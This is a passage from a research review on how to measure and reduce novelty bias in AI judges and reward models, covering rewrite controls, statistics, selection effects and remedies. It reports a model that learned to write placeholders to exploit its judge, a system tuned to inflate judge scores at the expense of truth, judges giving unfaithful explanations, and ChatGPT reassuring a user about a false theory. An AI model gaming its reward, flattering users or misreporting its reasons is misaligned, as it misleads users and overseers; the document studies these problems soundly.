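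A reward model gave one review that began with a vowel a score of −7.6 and a rewrite that began with a consonant a score of −5.6, so starting with a vowel seemed to lower the score. Reber and colleagues then had GPT-4o revise the rewrite to begin with a vowel again, and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites correctly shows that the first letter made no difference. Over the whole set, comparing originals with single rewrites produced a false effect that grew as the researchers added more typos, while comparing two rewrites gave an effect close to zero.

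The researcher can have a model rewrite a plain answer to make it novel, then rewrite the novel version to make it plain again. The final plain version serves as the neutral rewrite. More simply, the researcher can give the model the same instructions twice, once with the request for novelty and once without it.

Rewriting twice works only if the side effects are the same in both directions and change the score by the same amount whether or not the feature is present. Correcting typos fits both assumptions well, but the side effects of changing novelty may not. When a model rewrites a text to be more inventive, it might make the text vivid and a little unclear, while the same model might drop details when rewriting it to be plain. The researcher therefore still has to compare the finished versions.

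Rewording can push verdicts in one direction, so its effects may not average out. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) added typos, slang and broken punctuation to 3,822 replies about two people, then asked judges which person, if either, each reply supported. At a realistic level of noise, verdicts moved from "neither" to one of the people up to 120 times as often as they moved the other way. Some judges were affected more than others, with the heaviest mixture of noise changing 12.3% of verdicts for Llama-3.1-8B and 2.1% for GPT-5.4.

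A control can make an apparent bias disappear. Lukassen and colleagues added notes claiming that one answer's author belonged to a group that faces discrimination, such as refugees. For a typical judge that returns probabilities, these notes changed 3 more verdicts in 100 than repetition did. A neutral note about a software engineer had at least as much effect, so the changes are not evidence of prejudice.

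### Matching length, detail and confidence

Neutral rewrites remove the effect of rewording only if they match the novel versions in everything except novelty. If the novel versions are longer, the comparison mixes novelty with length. Researchers can't correct for this by assuming that judges like long answers. When Lukassen and colleagues padded answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded the padding, but all five of their text-writing judges from 2026 were biased against a better answer that had been padded.

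The researcher should set a narrow limit on how much the two versions can differ in length, and ask for a new rewrite when they differ by more, instead of cutting the text short. Both versions should make the same factual claims with the same degree of certainty. For example, "the axis might slouch" is a poor match for "the axis is tilted" because "might" makes the claim less certain.

Clarity also matters and is harder to measure. In one of Lukassen and colleagues' tests, both answers were correct and the better one was mainly clearer. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut accuracy from 99% to 42% for a typical judge that returns probabilities. The researchers note that an emotional rewrite can also make an answer less clear, so they can't say how much of the drop came from tone. Novel wording could reduce clarity too. A researcher could ask people who don't know the study's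 purpose to rate each version for clarity, then drop questions where the novel and neutral versions get different ratings.

### Checks before interpreting the verdicts

Ye and colleagues required each altered answer in their benchmark, CALM, to be as correct as the original and different enough to reveal a bias. A manipulation check tests both requirements. The researcher measures each version's surprise score, asks people to rate how unusual it seems, and has experts confirm that the novel version is as correct as the original.

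Automatic checks help but miss some problems. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) used a model to reject features whose rewrites changed more than intended, but some odd cases still got through, such as a loan applicant with a Hispanic-coded name and a Hindu affiliation. Such errors would be especially harmful in a test of novelty, because an improbable combination is itself novel.

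If one version fails the check, the researcher should drop that question from all five comparisons. Otherwise the comparisons will contain different questions, and some sets may be easier than others. The researcher should drop questions before seeing any verdicts, because keeping the pairs that a judge got wrong, as JudgeBench-Pro did, selects for difficult questions.

A competent judge should pick the right answer well over half the time when it sees the originals, and should usually give the same verdict when asked twice. Ye and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo kept 85.6% of its verdicts when it saw an identical prompt again, and 72.9% when they added an irrelevant remark, such as that one assistant loves pasta. The remark therefore accounts for the difference of about 13 points. Lukassen and colleagues built this subtraction into their measure of bias.

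An experiment can miss a bias in an unstable judge. Solar Decide, one of the probability-returning judges, changed about one in ten verdicts when it saw the same user question and answers again. In seven of its 12 tests, Lukassen and colleagues couldn't tell whether it was biased.

The experiment also needs testing. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) measured how extra training changes a model's behaviour. Kaplan first compared two samples from the same unchanged model, where the difference should be zero, and then trained models on medical advice with a known share of harmful examples to see how large a change the method could detect.

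A study of novelty could copy both steps by comparing two independent sets of neutral rewrites, which should show no bias, and then instructing the judge to favour unusual answers, which should produce a large bias. If the experiment can't detect a bias the researcher introduced deliberately, its failure to find one in an ordinary judge is weak evidence that the judge is unbiased. Making some versions slightly unusual and others very unusual would also show whether the effect grows with novelty.

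### Subtracting the judge's ordinary mistakes

A judge that picks a novel wrong answer may be bad at the question rather than biased toward novelty. Research on self-preference had the same problem. Earlier studies counted how often a judge preferred its own wrong answer to another model's right one, but a judge that couldn't solve the problem might also have picked another model's wrong answer.

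In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested for self-preference by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. They measured self-preference as the judge's probability of picking its own wrong answer minus its probability of picking the replacement. On a set of mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 8B picked its own wrong answers with an average probability of 32.9%, and other models' wrong answers with a probability 4.7 points higher, so it showed no sign of self-preference. Qwen2.5-72B's probability was 54.1% for its own wrong answers, 20 points higher than for the replacements. This difference was statistically significant, although it came from only 20 problems.

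Across nine datasets, the judges' uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. Part of this share follows from the definition, because the original measure counted mistakes made from uncertainty as self-preference, so even an unbiased judge would have scored above zero. A bias measure can therefore be misleading without a baseline, though some self-preference remained after accounting for uncertainty.

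The same reasoning gives a baseline for novelty. For each question, let P(novel wrong) be the probability that the judge prefers the novel wrong answer to the original right one, and let P(neutral wrong) be the same probability for the neutral rewrite. Their difference is the extra credit that the wrong answer gets for being novel. P(novel right) and P(neutral right) are the matching probabilities that the judge picks the right answer over the original wrong one. Averaging the two differences gives the novelty bias:

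bias = ½ × [P(novel wrong) − P(neutral wrong) + P(novel right) − P(neutral right)]

Suppose a judge prefers the mistaken explanation "Earth sidles up to the Sun" to the correct one in 30% of trials. If it prefers a neutrally worded version of the same mistake in 27%, the novel wording accounts for only 3 of the 30 percentage points.

Researchers can also match answers without rewriting them. Many models answer the same questions, so a researcher could pair an unusual wrong solution to a mathematics problem with a conventional one that reaches the same wrong number, and pair right solutions in the same way. This tests novel methods as well as novel wording, but the unusual solution may be worse in some other way. Roytburg and colleagues faced a similar risk, since two models can be wrong for different reasons. When they used only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, their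 results were similar but noisier.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A judge compares answers to each of 600 questions once in each of the five conditions. The right answer comes first in half the comparisons. The last column gives the log-odds of picking the right answer, ln(p / (1 − p)).

| Comparison | Picks the right answer | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Both originals | 80% | 1.386 |
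| Wrong answer neutrally rewritten | 75% | 1.099 |
| Wrong answer made novel | 68% | 0.754 |
| Right answer neutrally rewritten | 83% | 1.586 |
| Right answer made novel | 86% | 1.815 |

Log-odds are useful because the same change in percentage points means more near 0% or 100%. They also allow a simple model. Let q be the log-odds of picking the right answer when both are originals, r the advantage an answer gains from rewording, and n the extra advantage it gains from novelty. The log-odds of picking the right answer are q + r + n when the right answer is novel, and q − r − n when the wrong answer is. Half the difference between them is r + n, the effect of novelty and rewording together:

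(1.815 − 0.754) / 2 = 0.53

A researcher who had no neutral rewrites would report this as the effect of novelty. The odds ratio is 1.70, which would mean that making an answer novel multiplies the odds that the judge picks it by 1.70.

The neutral rewrites show how much of this comes from rewording alone. Their log-odds are q + r and q − r, so half the difference is r:

(1.586 − 1.099) / 2 = 0.24

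Subtracting this leaves n = 0.29, an odds ratio of 1.33, so nearly half of the apparent novelty bias came from rewording. If two answers seemed equally good, this judge would pick the novel one 57% of the time.

The formula based on probabilities gives a consistent result, a bias of 5 percentage points. Novelty raised the wrong answer's share of the verdicts from 25% to 32% and the right answer's from 83% to 86%, and the bias is the average of these two increases.

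The margin of error depends on the variance of each log-odds, which is 1 / (600 × p × (1 − p)). The variances for the four rewritten conditions add up to 0.0422. The effect is half of a combination of the four log-odds, so its variance is a quarter of that sum and its standard error is about 0.103. The 95% interval runs from about 0.09 to 0.49. This calculation treats the conditions as independent, although the judge saw the same questions in each.

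The researcher should also examine the effect on wrong and right answers separately. Relative to the neutral rewrites, novelty helped wrong answers by 0.34 and right answers by 0.23, a difference that chance could explain. If novelty had helped wrong answers but harmed right ones, the most likely explanation would be that novel versions made the comparison harder.

A condition in which both answers are novel can't measure the bias. Each answer gains r + n, so the gains cancel and the log-odds return to q. A judge would therefore still pick the right answer 80% of the time, however large the novelty bias. If accuracy fell to 70% in this condition, the researcher would learn that novel wording makes the answers harder to tell apart, which is useful to know but isn't bias.

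### Analysing paired verdicts

Because the judge sees every question in all the conditions, the researcher can compare its verdicts question by question. McNemar's test, which Arcuschin and colleagues used, counts only the questions on which the verdict changed. In the example, the judge was right on 450 questions when the wrong answer was neutral and 408 when it was novel. Suppose 90 verdicts changed, 66 towards the novel wrong answer and 24 away from it. The difference of 42 is 4.4 times its standard error (the square root of 90). If the researcher treated the two conditions as unrelated samples, the difference would be only 2.7 times its standard error.

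Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, shows how much pairing can help when comparing two models on the same questions. On a programming test with 164 questions, an unpaired analysis needs a difference of about 11 percentage points to reach statistical significance. Pairing the questions and averaging over repeated answers reduces that to between 2 and 4 points. A judge's verdicts also vary between runs, so averaging over repeats should also help when measuring novelty bias.

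Repeated verdicts don't count as new questions. If the judge sees each pair in both orders, the example has 1,200 verdicts per condition but only 600 independent questions. Several rewrites of one answer also count as one question. Kaplan wrote six versions of each question and treated the six as one unit, because answers to paraphrases tend to agree.

Bootstrapping accounts for both pairing and repetition. The researcher draws 600 questions at random from the original 600, allowing repeats, and keeps all the verdicts on each question together. The researcher then recalculates the novelty effect for 10,000 such draws, and the middle 95% of the results is the interval. If verdicts on the same question had a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of conditions, the example's interval would narrow to about 0.14 to 0.43.

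*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against the usual formula for confidence intervals when an experiment has fewer than a few hundred data points. It also describes how the formula can fail when questions come in groups, such as several about one passage. In that case, the researcher should resample whole groups.

A result of "no bias" is informative only if the experiment could have detected a bias. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends reporting the smallest difference that a study could detect, and found that many gaps between neighbouring models on leaderboards were too small to detect. If we treat the conditions as independent, the worked example has about an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.29. Detecting an effect half that size as reliably would take 2,400 questions. With only 100 questions, the odds ratio would have to be about 2 for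 the experiment to have the same chance of detecting the effect.

### Testing many biases at once

Testing more biases produces more false discoveries. If a judge has none of 20 suspected biases, an average of one will still pass the usual 5% threshold. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. The effect in the worked example has a p-value of about 0.005, which is convincing if novelty was the only bias tested. If novelty was one of 12, the threshold would be 0.0042 and the result would narrowly fail.

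A correction for multiple tests has to count every bias tested, including those the researcher later dropped. Arcuschin and colleagues divided the significance threshold by the number of features that entered testing. Lukassen and colleagues used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false discoveries among the reported biases. This procedure is less strict than dividing the threshold, so it suits a broad search whose results researchers will retest.

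A bias can be statistically significant but too small to matter. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) suggests choosing a range of effects too small to care about, and gives −0.18 to 0.18 in log-odds as a common choice. The interval in the worked example starts at 0.09. This is above zero, so the judge probably has a novelty bias, but it is also inside that range, so the bias could be negligible.

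### When rewriting is impossible

Some kinds of novelty can't be added without changing the answer's merit. A researcher who wants to know whether a judge overrates original research proposals has to use proposals that already exist. Regression can then adjust for measured differences between them. For a judge choosing between two texts, the equation could be

log-odds of choosing the first text = a + b × (difference in surprise score) + c × (difference in log length) + d × (difference in experts' quality ratings)

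This resembles Nik Khah and Bahreini's regression on stories, but adds quality ratings. A positive b again means a preference for the more surprising text. To test for a preference for originality, one would replace the surprise score with experts' ratings of originality.

Dubois and colleagues describe a general version of this method, which can include the judge, the question and the model that wrote each answer. Their examples use simulated data, so they demonstrate the calculation but provide no evidence about real judges. Adding human experts as judges in the same regression would be especially useful. If b were 0.5 for the AI judge and 0.2 for the experts, the AI judge would be adding 0.3 more log-odds per nat of surprise than the experts.

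Regression can remove only the differences that the researcher has measured. If surprising proposals tend to be weaker and the quality ratings are imprecise, the novelty coefficient b will reflect some of the unmeasured weakness, and a judge with no bias will appear to dislike novelty. Reber and colleagues found that, on real reward models, simple correlations greatly overstated the effects of length and complexity and understated the effect of sentiment, compared with their double-rewrite estimates. Those correlations did not adjust for other features as a regression would, but the gap is still a reason to prefer rewriting where possible.

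Human choices can also serve as the standard when a question has no correct answer. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used Reber and colleagues' method to make pairs of replies that differed in length, structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Three people voted on each of 100 pairs per feature. Reward models and people both strongly preferred replies with lists, and they disagreed on only about 15% of those pairs. AI judges chose flattering replies about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people, which is much better evidence of a bias than the preference for lists.

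The difference between those two rates is more informative than the share of pairs on which people and models disagree. If a model and a group of people each chose the novel version 80% of the time, but independently of each other, they would disagree on 32% of pairs even though neither favoured novelty more.

### Asking the judge for its reasons

Judges' explanations are unreliable, so asking them whether novelty influenced them is a poor substitute for an experiment, though it would take much less work. In one of Arcuschin and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4 assessed 2,500 loan applications. A single sentence about the applicant's religion made it approve minority-religion applicants 3.7 percentage points more often. When the decision changed, it cited religion in only 12.4% of its responses. In one pair of applications, it called the same debt-to-income ratio a serious concern in one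 and acceptable in the other.

Ye and colleagues found that judges' explanations reveal some biases but not others. Some judges praised answers for containing citations, even fake ones. But when told that an answer was a refined version of an earlier one, a judge gave it a higher score without mentioning the refinement. A judge might likewise praise an answer as "innovative" without mentioning subtler signs of novelty that affected its verdict. It might also use the word to justify a choice it would have made anyway.

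Asking for reasons can change the behaviour under study. Kaplan trained a model on harmful advice and found that the resulting change in behaviour almost disappeared from its answers when it reasoned first, but returned when Kaplan switched the reasoning off. Although Kaplan studied the model's own conduct rather than its verdicts on other answers, a researcher should test a judge with the same reasoning settings and request for an explanation that it will have in use.

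A judge's explanations are most useful for finding faults in the material. If a judge keeps objecting that the novel versions are vague or leave out a step, the researcher should check whether the complaint is fair and, if so, rewrite those versions and rerun the comparison.

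## What happens when a judge that overrates novelty selects ideas or training data?

A judge that slightly overrates novelty usually still picks better candidates than random selection would, but its picks are slightly worse and much more novel than an unbiased judge's. The damage can be far greater when developers tune a whole system to raise a judge's score. In one experiment, tuning for novelty and quality together cut the share of true claims by 46–68%. Rewarding surprise only after testing a claim keeps more of the claims true, but some of the surprises are redundant.

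### How selection magnifies a small bias

Suppose a judge scores each item as

score = quality + 0.5 × novelty + noise

Quality and novelty are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. The judge picks the highest-scoring of 16 items. On average, the top score is 1.766 standard deviations above the mean. To get the winner's expected quality, we multiply this by the covariance of quality with the score and divide by the score's standard deviation:

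1.766 × 1 / √(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 1.44

Without the novelty term, the result is 1.766 / √1.25, or 1.58. By the same method, the bias raises the winner's expected novelty from 0 to 0.72.

Quality may also tend to fall as novelty rises. If their correlation is −0.3, the covariance of quality with the biased score falls to 0.85 and the score's variance falls to 1.2.

| Correlation of quality and novelty | Judge | Winner's quality | Winner's novelty |
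|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unbiased | 1.58 | 0 |
| 0 | Biased | 1.44 | 0.72 |
| −0.3 | Unbiased | 1.58 | −0.47 |
| −0.3 | Biased | 1.37 | 0.32 |

The bias lowers quality by 0.14 standard deviations in the first case and 0.21 in the second. An unbiased judge could match the biased one's results with about 12 candidates in the first case and 10 in the second, so the bias wastes a quarter or more of the work of producing candidates.

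Developers also use judges to choose training data, for example, by having a model write 16 replies to each prompt and training it on the winners. If the model learned to match the winners on average, and its replies stayed as varied as before, three rounds of this would raise novelty by 2.2 standard deviations in the independent case. Quality would still improve, but by 0.41 less than with an unbiased judge. This estimate is probably optimistic because it assumes that very unusual replies are no worse than ordinary ones.

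### Research ideas before and after anyone tried them

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared ideas from people and an AI system before anyone had carried them out. Forty-nine language-processing researchers each proposed a new way of prompting language models. A system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated 4,000 ideas on each of the same seven topics, removed duplicates, and ranked the remaining 200 or so per topic by comparing them in pairs. A model then rewrote all the proposals in one style, and 79 experts reviewed them without knowing who wrote them.

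The experts gave the AI ideas an average of 5.64 out of 10 for novelty, against 4.84 for the human ideas. The overall scores were much closer, at 4.85 and 4.68. Across the reviews, overall scores had a correlation of 0.73 with novelty scores but only 0.10 with feasibility scores. The experts may have given novelty a lot of weight, or an idea they liked for other reasons may have struck them as more novel.

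The AI ranker's selection doesn't explain the high novelty ratings. One of the researchers picked 49 ideas by hand from the AI system's pool, and the experts rated those 5.81 for novelty. But the human ideas may have been weaker than usual. Thirty-seven of the 49 writers came up with theirs on the spot, and on average the writers placed their ideas in about the top 43% of their past ideas.

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested whether the ratings predicted results by randomly assigning 43 researchers to carry out 24 of the AI ideas and 19 of the human ones. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each and wrote short papers on what they found. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers and code, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

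| Score out of 10 | AI ideas before | AI ideas after | Human ideas before | Human ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' on all four measures. The AI ideas also ended up with lower scores on all four, but with only 43 projects, those final differences could be due to chance.

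The drop in novelty scores suggests that the first reviewers overestimated how original the AI ideas were. Si and colleagues let the later reviewers count more recent papers as existing work, but the same rule applied to the human ideas, whose novelty scores barely changed. Overestimation would also fit Gupta and Pruthi's finding that experts who searched for sources traced many AI proposals to earlier papers. Alternatively, disappointing results may have made the later reviewers less generous about everything, including novelty.

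Novelty scores fell the least of the four, however. The first reviewers were more wrong about whether the AI ideas would work, and some had written in their explanations that they were assuming success. Novelty may have made the ideas seem more promising than they were, but ambitious plans may have done so too. To save time and money, the researchers replaced human raters with automatic ratings in six AI proposals, but leaving out those six did not change the main result.

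The first novelty ratings also had almost no correlation with the later ones (−0.02 for the AI ideas). With 24 ideas, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.4. A better test of novelty bias would be to take ideas that reviewers expected to work equally well and check whether the more novel ones turned out worse.

### Does an AI judge's novelty score predict impact?

The ratings in those two studies came from people, but *HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) tested an AI judge by comparing its ratings with what researchers later published. Llama 3.3 70B wrote 200 research ideas, half of them after reading papers from before June 2023. Jiang looked for papers similar to each idea from the next 30 months and scored the idea by the citations and publication venue of its most successful match. An idea with no match scored zero.

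Among the ideas based on earlier papers, those the judge rated more novel had less impact by this measure, with a rank correlation of −0.29. Among the other ideas, the correlation was −0.14 and not statistically significant. Because −0.29 is close to the −0.3 in the calculation above, the larger loss would be the more realistic one if this were a fair measure of quality.

But Jiang acknowledges that the measure favours conformity. An idea scores well if it resembles published papers, and an original idea may resemble none of them. The model's training data also ran to December 2023, so it may have included some of the papers the model was supposed to predict. Copying those papers would produce unoriginal ideas with high scores, which would make the correlation more negative. The result therefore shows that this judge's novelty ratings poorly predict what researchers soon publish, but not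 that novel ideas are worse.

### Tuning a system to a judge's taste

Yang and Shi (2026), in *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, avoided this problem by checking claims against two benchmarks, NAS-Bench-201 and HPOBench, which record how well every neural network in a limited set performs. Models proposed claims of the form "this change to the network helps more when that other setting has this value".

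Claude Opus 5.5 then repeatedly revised the instructions and workflow for proposing claims. It aimed to raise an AI judge's score for novelty plus quality. The table shows the share of claims that were true when models proposed them directly and when models used the revised instructions and workflow.

| Model proposing claims | NAS-Bench-201, direct | NAS-Bench-201, tuned | HPOBench, direct | HPOBench, tuned |
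|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 79% | 43% | 82% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 87% | 28% | 90% | 42% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 69% | 26% | 89% | 35% |

In the five cases where the researchers measured the judge's scores at the time, the scores rose by 0.3 to 1.8 points on a scale from 2 to 20. Anyone who looked only at those scores would have concluded that the system had improved.

The tuned instructions banned two kinds of claim as obvious to experts, but these were the kinds most often true. On NAS-Bench-201, 27.5% of all possible claims of one banned kind were true, compared with 6.7% of the kind the tuned system mostly proposed instead. The ban can't explain the whole decline, because on HPOBench the tuned system's claims were also true less often than direct proposals of the same kind (35% to 43%, against 80% to 96%).

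In an earlier test, the judge's quality ratings tended to be higher when more of the claims were true, while its novelty ratings were higher when other models rated the claims unlikely. Because the two ratings were added, a false claim could still earn credit for being unlikely. The judge was following its instructions, so this result is better evidence of the danger of that scoring rule than of any bias in the judge. It also comes from a single tuned system.

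A second judge, GPT-6 Astra, rated the tuned system's claims higher for novelty but lower for quality in all six comparisons. The total scores it gave rose by at most a third of a point, so tuning to them might have done less harm.

Yang and Shi also found a way to select surprising claims without losing accuracy. Sonnet drafted 30 claims, then was told to keep ten that it rated at least 55% likely but predicted other models would rate below 50%. On NAS-Bench-201, 83% of the selected claims were true, compared with 79% of those it proposed directly. The number of true claims that other models had rated unlikely rose from 3.5 to 5.2 per set of ten.

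It isn't clear why this worked. When the researchers separately asked Sonnet how likely each claim was, it rated a smaller share of the claims it had kept above 55% than of the claims it had dropped. Much of the gain came from about ten recurring claims, and the researchers confirmed the gain for only one model on one benchmark.

### Letting results choose

Another option is to replace the judge with an experiment. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, built a system that turns research ideas into code, runs the code and measures the results. When models used those results to guide their next ideas, they found a training method that raised a small model's accuracy in mathematics from 48.0% to 69.4%, compared with 68.8% for the best solution from students on a graduate course. On a second task, the search cut training time from 35.9 to 19.7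 minutes, but the best human solution took 2.1 minutes.

Using the same results to train the model that proposed the ideas was less successful. The model's average idea improved but its best one did not, because it converged on a few simple ideas that were easy to carry out. Even an accurate measure of quality can therefore discourage originality if it rewards safe ideas, which is a problem when the developer needs only one excellent idea.

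### Systems that seek surprise

Some discovery systems reward surprise on purpose. *AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) describes one that receives a dataset but no research question. The system proposes a hypothesis, writes and runs code to test it, and measures how much the results change a language model's belief in the hypothesis.

The system asks the model several times whether the hypothesis is true before the test, then several times again after showing it the results. Suppose the model says "true" in 2 of 10 answers before and 9 of 10 after. The system's estimate of the model's belief rises from 25% to 55%, because the second estimate pools all 20 answers. The result counts as surprising because the estimate crossed 50%. The size of the surprise is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two distributions of belief, which here is 2.4 nats.

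This differs from a judge's novelty score because an odd hypothesis gets no reward unless a test changes the model's belief in it. That protection depends on the quality of the test. On one dataset, annotators found that about 98% of the sampled experiments were valid and that the code carried them out faithfully. But valid experiments can still produce false results by chance, and the system tests up to 500 hypotheses on a dataset. Searching for surprise may also favor these false results, much as surprising findings in psychology replicated less often.

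People with scientific or technical degrees were also surprised by 67% of the results that the system counted as surprising. When the researchers instead rewarded hypotheses that the model called surprising, the figure was only 11%. Measuring the change in the model's belief was evidently a much better way to find results that surprise people than asking the model for its opinion. However, the annotators rated the hypotheses about equally interesting and useful under either reward. They also weren't asked to accept the findings as established, so the 67% doesn't measure how many are correct.

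Many results count as surprising because the model guessed wrong. *StatefulDiscovery* (2026) examined results from a hurricane dataset and found that the evidence usually lowered the model's belief in the hypothesis. It cautions that the reward measures changes in a model's belief, and these may not change how scientists understand the subject.

The system can also count much the same finding as surprising twice, because its initial belief doesn't take earlier findings into account. In *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026) asked experts to review the system's findings alongside the most similar earlier ones. The experts judged that earlier findings largely implied 13 of 44 surprising findings in neuroscience and 8 of 32 in social science. Showing the model relevant earlier findings before asking for its initial belief reduced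 the number of surprising findings by 37.5%.

Changing the reward to match didn't help the system find more results that were still surprising given what it had already found. It found 31% more of them when the researchers changed which hypotheses it tested. They filtered out hypotheses on which earlier findings had already changed the model's belief, and favoured those least like previous ones.

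### Rewarding novelty in training

Training can reward novelty without rewarding errors if the bonus depends on quality. *ExTra* (2026) rewards a model for differing from earlier answers only when its answer is correct. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) multiplies a quality score by a diversity score instead of adding them. Suppose a poor but unusual reply scores 0.1 for quality and 1.0 for diversity, while a good but ordinary one scores 0.8 and 0.2. Adding the scores ranks the poor reply higher, by 1.1 to 1.0, but multiplying them ranks the good one higher, by 0.16 to 0.10.

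Even when the scores are multiplied, diversity can make up for some loss of quality. If the poor reply scored 0.2 for quality, it would win by 0.20 to 0.16. The strict condition in *ExTra* prevents this, but it works only for answers that a computer can check, which excludes most creative writing and research proposals.

Training a model to be more varied or creative needn't reduce the quality or accuracy of its output. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) increased the variety of a model's creative writing while maintaining or improving its quality score. In *Training Emergent Joint Associations* (2025), an AI judge rewarded a model for creative associations, and the model's accuracy on its tasks rose along with the reward. The judge's scores also had a correlation of 0.78 with people's creativity ratings of a sample of stories. Accuracy and creativity could both have improved simply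 because training continued, so this doesn't show that one caused the other.

Sinhahajari and colleagues showed that AI judges have given high marks for originality to research questions that experts found obvious. An unreliable judge is a riskier source of reward because the model being trained can learn to exploit its mistakes. In *Debate as Reward* (2026), a model that was supposed to propose research ideas learned to write placeholders instead. The judge had the real paper's abstract for comparison, so it filled in the missing idea and gave the model credit. The researchers tried more than fifty prompts for the judge and eventually had several AI agents deliberate over each idea.

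All of these experiments deliberately rewarded novelty, diversity or research ideas, so they don't show how much harm an unintended novelty bias would do in ordinary training, where developers ask the judge only which reply is better.

### Chatbots that endorse a user's theory

Chatbots have also told people that mistaken theories were breakthroughs. The best-documented case is Allan Brooks, a recruiter from the Toronto area, whom Hill and Freedman (2025) interviewed for the New York Times article *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral. Here's How It Happens*. In May 2025, Brooks spent about 300 hours over three weeks talking to ChatGPT and came to believe he had discovered a mathematical formula that could take down the internet and power a levitation beam. He asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and ChatGPT reassured him each time, according to the version of the article in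 DT Next.

The belief ended after Brooks consulted another chatbot, Google's Gemini. Michigan Public (2026) reports that when he confronted ChatGPT, it finally responded that none of it was real. Brooks told the station that he had suicidal thoughts and is now in therapy. He is suing OpenAI, as Milton (2026) describes in *Man vs. Machine*.

Flattery could explain most of this. The user had put weeks of work into his own theory, and each request for a reality check was another opportunity for ChatGPT to flatter him. A chatbot that tended only to agree might have become more doubtful when he did, but it could also have treated his questions as requests for reassurance. ChatGPT's eventual admission suggests that it could reject the theory, so its earlier praise may not have reflected a settled misjudgement.

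ChatGPT may also have mistaken unfamiliar mathematics for original mathematics. Gemini's different answer doesn't rule this out, because Brooks changed both the model and the conversation. Such cases also don't show how often either error happens, since newspapers report the most dramatic ones.

A controlled test could separate flattery from novelty bias by giving a chatbot equally mistaken theories, some familiar and some unusual, and presenting each as either the user's own or a stranger's. Flattery would raise its ratings of the user's theories, even the familiar ones, while novelty bias would raise its ratings of unusual theories, even a stranger's. If ratings rose mainly for the user's unusual theories, the two faults would be reinforcing each other, and fixing either one would help. The test should include both short and long conversations, because a chatbot that rejects a theory at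 first might endorse it after days of encouragement.

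## What reduces novelty bias without creating the opposite bias?

The easiest remedy is to hide irrelevant dates and labels from the judge so that they can't influence its verdict. Researchers have tested most other remedies only on other biases, such as a preference for citations, so their effect on novelty bias is uncertain. Many of those tests also can't detect overcorrection, in which a judge that used to overrate unusual answers starts to underrate them.

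### How a remedy can overcorrect

Suppose developers train a judge on pairs in which the unusual answer is always wrong. The judge may learn to examine unusual answers more carefully, or it may learn to reject anything unusual. Either lesson would raise its score on similar pairs, but the second would also make it reject correct new results.

The crossed design can distinguish the two because the novel answer is right in some comparisons and wrong in others. The table repeats the judge's results from the earlier worked example and adds invented results for the same judge after retraining.

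| Comparison | Picks the right answer before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer neutrally rewritten | 75% | 75% |
| Wrong answer made novel | 68% | 85% |
| Right answer neutrally rewritten | 83% | 83% |
| Right answer made novel | 86% | 70% |

The judge's novelty bias of 5 points has become a familiarity bias of 11.5 points. A test that made only wrong answers novel would miss this and show a 17-point gain in accuracy. Overall accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the judge's average accuracy on the two novel comparisons has barely moved, from 77% to 77.5%.

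### Hiding dates, labels and style

Hiding the invented dates from the judges that Marioriyad and colleagues tested would have prevented date swaps from changing their verdicts. The main risk is hiding a date that matters. A judge needs to know the date of a medical recommendation, but not of an explanation of the seasons.

Novel wording is harder to hide because it is part of the answer. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, tested a method for citations that might also work for wording. A model turns each answer into a plain record of its conclusion, reasoning and any missing steps, leaving out the citations. A second call to the model then compares the records.

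The researchers tried this on 100 pairs in which both answers were correct, but only one had citations, and that one omitted or weakened a necessary step. Five judges picked the more complete answer in 96.5% to 100% of comparisons and never picked the other. However, the first call had already noted the missing steps, so part of the judging may have happened there. The method also cost more than five times as much as asking a judge once.

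A model summarising an original idea may also turn it into the familiar idea it most resembles, so experts would need to check that the records preserve what was new.

### Warning the judge

Warning a judge about a bias takes very little effort. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested warnings about seven biases, but novelty bias was not one of them. On pairs with fake citations, a warning about appeals to authority raised Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy from 78.8% to 90.6% and Gemma 4's from 51.0% to 74.8%.

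Asking the judge to review its first verdict for this bias helped less than the warning did. The review corrected 28 of Claude's 106 mistakes, while the warning corrected 62. Claude typically identified the citation as fake and the claim as false, but still concluded that its verdict was unbiased.

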